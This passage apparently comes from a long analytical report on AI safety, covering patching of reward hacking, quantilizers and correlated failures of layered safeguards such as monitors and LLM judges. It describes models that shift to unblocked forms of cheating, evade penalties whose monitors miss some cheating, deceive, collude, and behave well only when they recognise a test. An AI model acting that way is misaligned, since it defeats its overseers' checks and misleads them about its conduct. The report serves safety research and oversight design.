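| 49 | 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

Each ban on the random system makes progress that the programmers could measure, but the maximizer behaves as badly just before the last ban as it did on the first day. If each increase in capability also adds a few new bad options at the top, the programmers may never finish. But the case assumes narrow bans. If each ban covered ten bad options, the programmers would need only five bans.

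The middle column describes a quantilizer, the design that supplied one of the four techniques in Nardo's hodge-podge. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which came from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor's example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would take the most profitable plan even if it caused a crash, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random and would probably avoid that plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple taken is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected it.

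A quantilizer that chooses at random from the best fraction q of its options is at most 1/q times as likely to make a bad choice as a system that chooses at random from all of them. In the toy example, one option in 20 is bad, so a q of 10 percent limits the chance of a bad choice to 50 percent, which is where the quantilizer starts. That is a terrible rate, but if only one option in 10,000 were bad, the limit would be one in 1,000. A smaller q makes the system more effective and less safe. A quantilizer choosing from the best 1 percent would do no better than the maximizer for the first 40 bans, because everything it could choose would be bad.

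So the protection depends on bad options being rare among those the system draws from. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a trusted set of options would come from. It could come from a record of what people have done in similar situations, since people seldom do anything catastrophic, but this would also tie the system to what people already do. The risk also adds up over many decisions. A system that takes a one-in-1,000 chance of a bad outcome 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of at least one. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

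### Eurisko and the naval rules

Arbital points out that people search for gaps too. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to a nearly identical one that is barely legal. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame, is an early example of a computer program doing this.

The game's rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Lenat (1983) describes how Eurisko's rules of thumb led to the idea of using warships as the tenders. A moderately damaged ship in the front line could then trade places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation, near the end of a nearly stalemated battle. The tournament's directors disliked the result, so they changed the rules for 1982 to make the exchange slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more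 loopholes than they removed. One involved a damaged ship sinking itself so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

It is uncertain how much of this was Eurisko's work. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that the winning fleet emerged from weeks of experiments and some 10,000 simulated battles, and that Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that even this split gave the program too much credit, since Lenat had a reason to promote it. The split matters little for the argument about rules, because Lenat and Eurisko searched together and a change in the rules gave them new gaps to find. But Eurisko is weak evidence that a program would find such gaps unaided.

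### Christiano's reply, and Armstrong's

In a comment on Arbital's entry, Christiano agreed with most of it but drew a different lesson. He doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes one thing and relies on an ad hoc penalty to rule out some bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed". He thought any design with this problem was probably unworkable for many other reasons, so reasonable researchers would work on something else. He concluded from the argument that people shouldn't give a powerful system an explicitly defined goal to maximize.

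The entry's author answered that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. Christiano had proposed agents that do whatever a person would approve of, and he didn't expect them to maximize in this sense. The author expected that they would, once someone worked out in detail how to build them.

Christiano was right that nobody writes a utility function for a language model and subtracts points for heroin. But developers do train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This training is itself a search, whether or not the finished model searches for anything. The scoring is often a flawed stand-in for what developers want, the space of possible behavior is enormous, and developers who find the model cheating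 often add a penalty. All three of Arbital's conditions can therefore hold for a system that has no explicit goal.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested treating patches as examples to learn from. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few rounds, the robot could look for what the prohibitions have in common and conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. Armstrong hoped that a system given a varied set of patches could go much further and infer prohibitions that nobody had written down.

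Armstrong's proposal works best when the rule people want is simpler than the alternatives. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors, so a system that prefers simple rules tends to find it. But when people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than whatever they meant to teach. Armstrong worried about a version of this problem, in which the system learns to manipulate the people who write the patches.

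According to Arbital, people are unlikely to pin down everything they care about with a set of hand-labeled examples. Even the single word "poisonous" refers to an extremely complicated set of molecules, and "bad" covers far more. Researchers can now measure how far a correction spreads beyond its examples.

### Training away ten faults

The most extensive test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In it, AI agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, with five agents working on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. A method scored zero if any benchmark did not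 improve, and it was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues measured each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), 82 percent for deception, 79 percent for obeying instructions hidden in a document, and 67 percent for complying with disguised harmful requests. They closed 60 percent for social bias, 57 percent for privacy violations, about 40 percent each for power seeking, hallucination and concealing uncertainty, and 26 percent for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy attempts.

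The fixes also worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were targeting. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For almost every fault, the gains also held in simulated conversations where another AI model tried to draw out the bad behavior.

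This is roughly what Armstrong hoped for, but it depended on having varied benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and did 12 percent worse than no training on the other. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark for disguised requests, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average on unseen tests. As Arbital would predict, these narrow fixes left neighboring cases open.

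*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found a similar pattern among three faults: sycophancy, needlessly long answers, and cheating on programming tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, detectors trained on either of the first two faults scored about 0.76 on the other. Detectors trained on one of those two and tested on cheating, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Detectors trained on all three faults achieved nearly the best results on each.

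Correcting one fault could also have made another worse. Chen and colleagues checked for this in two week-long runs on much larger models, scoring ten kinds of harmful behavior together. In the first run, 116 of 340 trained versions improved on all ten, and a significant decline on any of them occurred only twice. In the second, 141 of 227 improved on all ten, and there were no significant declines.

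The fixes had drawbacks in other areas. In the main study, the models followed detailed instructions less well after each of the ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten declines out of ten are hard to put down to chance. In the week-long runs, a check that Chen and colleagues had installed beforehand rejected the highest-scoring versions because they refused too many harmless requests. The agents were searching for a high safety score, and the easiest way to get one was to make a model refuse more. Excessive refusal was therefore a nearest unblocked strategy in the search for fixes, and people blocked it only because they had foreseen it.

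Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a serious omission here, because a 30-minute correction doesn't reward the model for returning to its old behavior in a new form.

### Closing one route while another still pays

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied models in that situation. They trained a coding model with automatic tests that three families of cheating could fool. When about 40 percent of the model's answers were cheating, they made three copies and continued training each one with a different family left open and the other two blocked. In every copy, cheating shifted to the family that was still rewarded. After sixty more training steps, that family accounted for 49 to 61 percent of answers. In the original run, where nothing was blocked, all cheating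 together had leveled off at about 65 percent.

They also replaced the flawed tests with accurate ones. Cheating fell from 40 percent to 6 percent within 20 steps, and then to 3 percent. But when they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps after the change, cheating returned to 25 percent in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The accurate tests had nearly stopped the cheating without removing what the model had learned about how to do it.

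A penalty can do the same when its monitor misses some kinds of misbehavior. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat in three ways, using a monitor that detected only one. The penalty eliminated that kind of cheating. Another kind, which the model had used on 1.6 percent of puzzles before this training, rose to about 26 percent, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating. The penalty still helped, because without it the model cheated on most of the puzzles. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors that would produce this effect, so their result shows that it can happen but not how often.

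Their alternative, called GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an answer, training changes only one of these sets, which the developers delete at the end. The monitor never affects the reward, so cheating that it misses earns no more than cheating that it catches. After the deletion, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In Arbital's terms, GRAFT leaves Xᵢ available during training, which removes the pressure to find Xᵢ₊₁. It can fail if what the deleted parameters learn about detected cheating doesn't extend to the undetected kinds.

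*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes another way to avoid that pressure by telling the model during training that a loophole exists and leaving the message out afterward. The models cheated almost every time in training but hardly at all without the message. When Ward and colleagues tried this method, it reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) came closest to reproducing Arbital's story. They simulated institutional rules, such as airline ticket conditions and drug patent law, and rewarded a model for strategies that scored well under them. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written patch. In five environments they continued for 100 rounds, and the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Its scores had peaked early, so the patches did reduce what it gained from cheating.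 But many patches addressed a strategy's visible form rather than how it worked, and the model adapted to their wording. In a separate test, the researchers raised the penalties in the rules up to 20-fold, which delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

In the same study, a model that was given the growing list of patches but didn't learn from its rewards rediscovered 43 percent of the loopholes that real regulators had closed, compared with 61 percent for the model that did learn. However, the researchers had built in a strong incentive to look for gaps, because the reward gave extra credit for beating the best score so far and nothing for breaking a patch. The study also relied on other AI models to simulate the institutions and judge the results.

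Unlike these researchers, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) were trying to run an ordinary training program. They reached a similar conclusion in *Avalon-M1* while training teams of AI agents on 147 sets of tasks. During the run they made 305 fixes to the tasks, some for cheating and others for faults such as broken grading. They report that blocking one way of cheating often only led to another. An audit after one such fix found that 24 of 66 sessions had obtained the answers by a different route. Those sessions averaged 0.58 on the task, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

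Zarov and colleagues advise developers to "close the property, not the symptom". The fixes that lasted enforced what the task was supposed to require, for example by generating new test cases each time so that a list of known answers was no use. These fixes were also patches, added after the developers found a problem. So a long list of patches may still work against a system that searches for gaps, if each patch removes what made a whole group of options attractive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that cheating can persist when its surface form changes, which is why fixes aimed at the form tend not to last.

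### Measuring how much a patch displaces

These results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues corrected faults when nothing was rewarding the model for them, and their fixes spread to new cases. In the studies of cheating, the reward still paid for some form of the fault after the patch, and training found that form. The open question is how often ordinary training is like the second situation, and researchers could answer it by training two copies of a model, one with a patch and one without, and comparing them:

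displacement = rise in other forms of the fault / fall in the patched form

If a patch removes 40 percentage points of cheating and other forms rise by 10, displacement is 0.25. A value near 0 would mean the system finds the remaining gaps mostly by accident, so the benefits of successive patches accumulate. If the value were near 1, almost all the cheating that a patch removed would return in other forms. For the penalty that Ward and colleagues tested, displacement was at most about a half. Researchers would have to look for forms of cheating that the developers' monitors miss, because measuring with those monitors alone would give a displacement of 0 whatever the true value.

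The most informative result would come from tasks that nobody had picked to produce the effect. Zarov and colleagues audited tens of thousands of sessions every few days, so they could compare rates of other cheating before and after many of their fixes, although the model was also changing. For a second test, researchers could put Chen and colleagues' corrected models through long reinforcement learning that rewards the old faults in forms the correction never covered. They could then see whether the faults return faster or slower than in uncorrected models.

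If displacement stayed near 0 in such tests while models became much more capable, critics would lose their main reason for expecting a system to find the next gap. If displacement rose with capability, successful patches on weaker models would be little evidence that patches will work on stronger ones. Displacement could still rise later even if it is low today because, as *Embedded Agency* warns, a system's search may start working against its designers only once the search is powerful enough.

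## Do the add-ons fail together?

Layers help most when they fail in different cases. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition defeats several safeguards at once. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami disabled almost all the plant's backup generators.

The condition doesn't have to be as dramatic as a tsunami. Suppose a developer has three layers, each of which misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If they fail independently, all three miss one request in 1,000. But suppose that one request in ten is hard, perhaps because it concerns a subject the designers never considered. Each layer misses a hard request with probability 0.91 and an easy one with probability 0.01. Each still misses 10 percent overall, but now

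probability that all three miss = 0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.075

That is 7.5 percent, or 75 times the figure for independent layers. The layers don't affect one another in this example, and they fail independently within both the hard requests and the easy ones. They fail together only because the same requests are hard for all of them.

More layers of the same kind would help very little. If seven were added to the original three, all ten would still miss about 3.9 percent of requests, compared with one in 10 billion if they failed independently. A single new layer that caught half of the hard requests would help as much as those seven. If a system or an attacker searching for gaps learns to pick hard requests every time, all three original layers will miss 75 percent of them.

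### Models of shared failure

Eckhardt and Lee gave this idea a general form in 1985, for computer programs that different people write to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so write θ for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Then

probability that two programs both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. Since it can't be negative, two such programs fail together at least as often, on average, as independent ones would. In the example above, the average is 0.1 and the variance is about 0.073, so two layers would both miss 8.3 percent of requests instead of 1 percent.

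Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from different methods of development. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance of the two θs replaces the variance. The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that two layers each find a different tenth of requests hard. Only 0.19 percent of requests then get past both, compared with 1 percent for independent layers. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, call this "forcing diversity" and say there is little experimental evidence of how well it works. In their tests, pairing programs written by AI models improved reliability, but the gain depended on the programming language and on how the models generated the code.

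Nuclear engineers often use a cruder rule, the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components together. If each of n components fails with probability q, then

probability that all fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

When q and β are both 0.1, three layers fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, and adding more layers can't bring that below 1 percent. Engineers can estimate β from the operating records of many similar plants. AI developers have no such records, even though the joint failure rate depends heavily on β. It would take a β of about 0.75 to reproduce the 7.5 percent in the first example.

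### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. The calculations behind this method, called N-version programming, assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

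Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million new test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

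Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all of them was about 700 in a million. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the test cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once on two of the test cases.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't copied one another. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which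 parts of the problem were hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected along with several of his former students. They said that the programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem with too little testing, and that their own, more rigorous experiment had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different mistakes in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics also hadn't published a test of whether their programs failed independently. A NASA study had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected independence, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

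Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, but they never claimed, as people sometimes suppose, that redundancy was useless. By their figures, an average single program failed about 700 times in a million, while groups of three programs that voted failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once. So voting did make the software much more reliable, though by far less than the theory predicted. Almeida and colleagues also cite later work by Cai and others, in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner process greatly reduced shared failures.

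*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. The agents differed in model, surrounding software and programming language, and produced 48 acceptable programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against a prediction of 115. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But the other groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a typical single program, so whether voting helped depended mostly on which programs were in the group.

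### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Programs written to one specification are about as similar as safeguards can be. Alignment techniques differ much more in how they work, but critics of stacking suspect that most of them fail in the same few hard cases. Dung and Mai made a first attempt to check this by choosing seven techniques and seven failure modes, then judging whether each failure mode would give each technique a real chance of failing.

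Three of the techniques train a model on judgments made by people or AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people rate highly. RLAIF replaces some or all of those people with an AI system that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

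The other four are more varied:

- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

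| Failure mode | Techniques that Dung and Mai mark as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification (debate unclear) |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
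| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate (Scientist AI unclear) |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behavior in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training turns into something dangerous elsewhere | All except Scientist AI |

The three feedback techniques are cheap, and developers can easily combine them, but they share five of the seven failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are also vulnerable to collusion, which RLHF avoids because only people give the feedback. So adding the other two to RLHF wouldn't cover any more failure modes. It might still make each failure less likely, but this kind of table can't show that.

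Debate and representation engineering look complementary. Representation engineering can fail if a model learns to deceive before the technique is applied, whereas debate gives each system a reason to expose the other's lies. Debate has trouble under five conditions, including collusion and tasks that are hard to judge, and representation engineering handles all but one of them. Dung and Mai conclude that the combination prevents almost all the failure modes.

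That conclusion seems too hopeful to me in one respect that the table itself makes visible.

Dangerous generalization could defeat both representation engineering and debate. The two could also fail together for different reasons. Deception defeats representation engineering and collusion defeats debate, and a model that deceives its developers may well be willing to collude.

Representation engineering and Scientist AI would make a better pair, because the same table marks no failure mode against both. But Scientist AI would probably be expensive and less capable than ordinary models, so developers might not build it. Dung and Mai also say that nobody knows yet whether it can be combined with today's training methods.

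Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. This matters because they call it promising for having so few failure modes. It has two according to the table but four according to the text, which is twice as many as representation engineering.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". The marks are judgments based on reading, not experiments. Two techniques with the same mark might fail in quite different cases, like the two layers that were each weak on a different tenth of requests. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, which may be the most independent layers. Its method is the most useful part, because anyone who disagrees with a mark can change it and see which combinations still hold up.

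### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have much better data on AI systems that check other AI systems. Many layers now work this way, including automated monitors and graders. Developers often use models from several companies, hoping the models will make different errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied 130 models and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend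 continues, AI checkers will become less independent while people come to rely on them more.

Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend. Capable models might make similar mistakes because they now get the easy questions right and all fail on the hard ones that remain, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the trend, since accurate models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

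Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong answer.

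A majority vote is a demanding test because it fails when most of the models are wrong. If any one monitor can raise the alarm, the set fails only when every monitor misses the problem. That arrangement would make better use of the one model that has the right answer, but it would also raise more false alarms.

For such a set, even the correlations between pairs may not show how often all the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time and each pair fails together 1 percent of the time, as independence predicts. All three could still fail together anywhere from never to 1 percent of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of math problems, more than the 2.3 percent predicted by a standard model of their pairwise correlations. The 5.2 percent figure rests on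 only 17 problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

Using models from different companies may help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

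With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. The formula shows why improving accuracy can help more than lowering the correlation. If both models accept 20 percent of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they share errors on 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2 percent. Lowering both error rates to 15 percent instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 percent.

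This qualifies Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of other techniques. The advice is right when the overlap is much smaller, but using a different brand of model may not reduce it enough.

Older work on reward models found the same limit. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and developers had hoped that combining several would stop the trained model from exploiting the flaws of any one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that these ensembles reduced such exploitation, known as reward hacking, but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage. But sometimes all the members made similar errors, and the trained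 model exploited those.

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and similar tasks, so it doesn't show how often real safeguards fail together. It applies most directly to safeguards that rely on a language model's judgment, unlike a limit on which computers a system can reach. Goel and colleagues mention a case closer to safety. Researchers had proposed removing dangerous knowledge from a model to complement training it to refuse, but later work found that the two had much the same effect on the model.

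### When a safeguard adds risk

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safeguards can cause accidents as well as fail to prevent them. He was concerned with systems whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways and in which one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Each safety device added to such a system brings new parts and new ways to fail. For example, the designers of the Fermi reactor near Detroit added a piece of metal late in the project as a safety feature. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

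A small calculation shows how this could limit the number of layers worth having. Suppose independent layers each miss 10 percent of harms, but each also has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster itself. The total risk is then roughly

0.1ⁿ + 0.001n

The chance of failure falls from about 10 percent with one layer to 0.4 percent with three, then starts to rise as more are added. The best number of layers depends on the two rates, which nobody knows for AI safeguards.

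The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that redundancy can also change how people behave. Guards may be less watchful if they expect other guards to notice an intruder, and each extra guard is another person who might help a thief. People may also take bigger risks because they trust the backup. In 1986, managers approved the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* partly because each joint in its boosters had a backup rubber ring. Cold weather stiffened both rings, and the shuttle broke apart.

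Advocates of N-version programming felt this temptation too. As Knight and Leveson point out, Avizienis suggested saving money by combining versions that had not gone through the usual testing. Someone else proposed buying programs by mail from hobbyists. If developers test each layer less because there are several, they can lose much of the benefit of having several.

AI developers could make similar mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, but someone who assumed they were independent would have expected 99.99 percent. A developer who made that assumption might release a system they would have held back if they had relied on a single judge that reported its uncertainty. Safeguards can also interfere with one another directly. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering might teach a model to deceive more effectively, which would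 weaken every later safeguard that depends on the model's honesty. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that separate components may share a tool interface through which all of them can be compromised.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues drew more hopeful conclusions from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are dangerous to run but have few accidents. They credited much of this safety record to people who constantly checked one another's work. Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, had ordinary causes such as a failure to learn from a similar incident at another plant. The accident also showed the value of a last layer, because the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

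Perrow and Sagan give good reasons to examine each new layer, but not to prefer fewer layers in general. The danger is greatest when a layer shares parts with the system it protects or changes how that system is trained. A simple limit on spending or computer access that needs no information from the model is much less likely to cause an accident. False confidence is harder to prevent by design, and the best defense is probably to publish how often the layers fail together.

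### How many assumptions can fail

Two layers can look different and still depend on the same assumption. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests measuring a plan's "safety margin" by how many assumptions can fail while at least one argument for its safety still holds. A plan supported by only one argument, which needs all its assumptions, has a margin of zero. Demski would be delighted with even a single AI safety measure that reached zero, because that would require one argument people could be confident in.

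The margin is one less than the size of the smallest set of assumptions whose failure would defeat every argument. If three arguments each use a different pair of three assumptions, any two failures defeat them all, so the margin is one. Now suppose ten monitors each have their own argument, but every argument assumes the model can't tell when people are testing it. The margin is zero, however different the monitors are, because all ten arguments fail if that assumption is false.

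By this measure, the three feedback techniques in Dung and Mai's table have a margin of zero, because any one of five conditions would make all three fail. Debate combined with representation engineering also has a margin of zero, because dangerous generalization would make both fail. Representation engineering combined with Scientist AI would have a margin of at least one, if the table is right and someone can make the two work together.

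The margin doesn't measure how likely the assumptions are to fail, or whether they would fail together. If Demski's three assumptions are each true with probability 0.9 and are independent, at least one argument holds with probability 0.972. If one mistake would make all three false, that probability is only 0.9, although the margin is still one. So the margin is best used to find a shared assumption that nobody had noticed, which can then be included in a probability model.

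### Measuring the overlap

Ordinary operating records can't show how often layers fail together. When the first filter blocks a request, the request never reaches the second, so developers don't learn what the second would have done. In a test, they can let every request through to every layer and record each verdict. The most useful number is then

failure rate of a layer on what the others miss = cases that all layers miss / cases that all the other layers miss

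If the layers are independent, this equals the layer's ordinary failure rate. In the example at the start of this section, the third layer's ordinary failure rate is 10 percent, but this figure is 91 percent. A developer who saw that number would know that the third layer was adding almost nothing.

Such tests are practical for moderate failure rates. If two layers together miss 1 percent of harmful requests, testers need about 2,900 requests to find 29 that get past both and can be used to test a third. Some requests have to come from skilled people trying to defeat the whole set, because random requests will be mostly easy. Developers should also repeat the test on each new generation of models, since Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap could grow.

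Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, so the rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors. But the method misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a model trained to be consistent will make nearly all its mistakes that way.

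Testing can't, in practice, establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Without that assumption, testing layers one at a time no longer avoids the need for millions of trials. To show directly that a set of layers fails less than once in a million cases, testers would need about 3 million trials without a joint failure.

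The case for stacking would be much stronger if a new layer kept catching its usual share of what the others missed, even against skilled testers and on stronger models. If it caught hardly any, the layers would be failing on mostly the same cases, and together they would give little more protection than one. Either result could mislead if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because the data would then leave out the condition under which the layers fail.

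## What do the flaws found so far say about those still hidden?

Suppose three people review an alignment proposal in turn. Each finds a new flaw, and the designers patch all three. A critic will expect a fourth reviewer to find another, while a defender will point out that three fewer flaws remain. Either could be right, because the proposal's safety now depends on any flaws the reviewers missed.

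### How much a patch count shows

The three flaws matter more if reviewers seldom find flaws in good designs. Let a be the chance that a review finds a new flaw when the core is unsound, and b the chance when the core is sound. If the reviews are independent, then after n reviews that each find a flaw,

odds that the core is unsound = earlier odds × (a / b)ⁿ

If a is 80 percent and b is 20 percent, finding three flaws in three reviews multiplies the odds that the core is unsound by 64. A reader who began at 10 percent should now put the chance at about 88 percent. If b is 70 percent instead, the same three flaws multiply the odds by only about 1.5, and 10 percent becomes about 14 percent.

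The higher value of b is probably more accurate for proposals that researchers test on paper. ARC's rules allow even very unlikely counterexamples, and a skilled breaker can find one for almost any plan. Failures during normal use of a running system are better evidence, since a sound design should produce few of them.

A review that finds no flaws is also evidence, and with the first pair of numbers it shifts the odds 4 to 1 toward a sound core. Suppose ten people review one proposal and four of them find flaws, while a single person reviews another proposal and finds none. The first record favors a sound core by 16 to 1 and the second by only 4 to 1, even though the first proposal has four patches and the second has none. A proposal that nobody reviewed would also have no patches, but there would be no evidence in its favor. People rarely publish a review that found nothing, so a reader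 usually sees the four flaws and not the six clean reviews.

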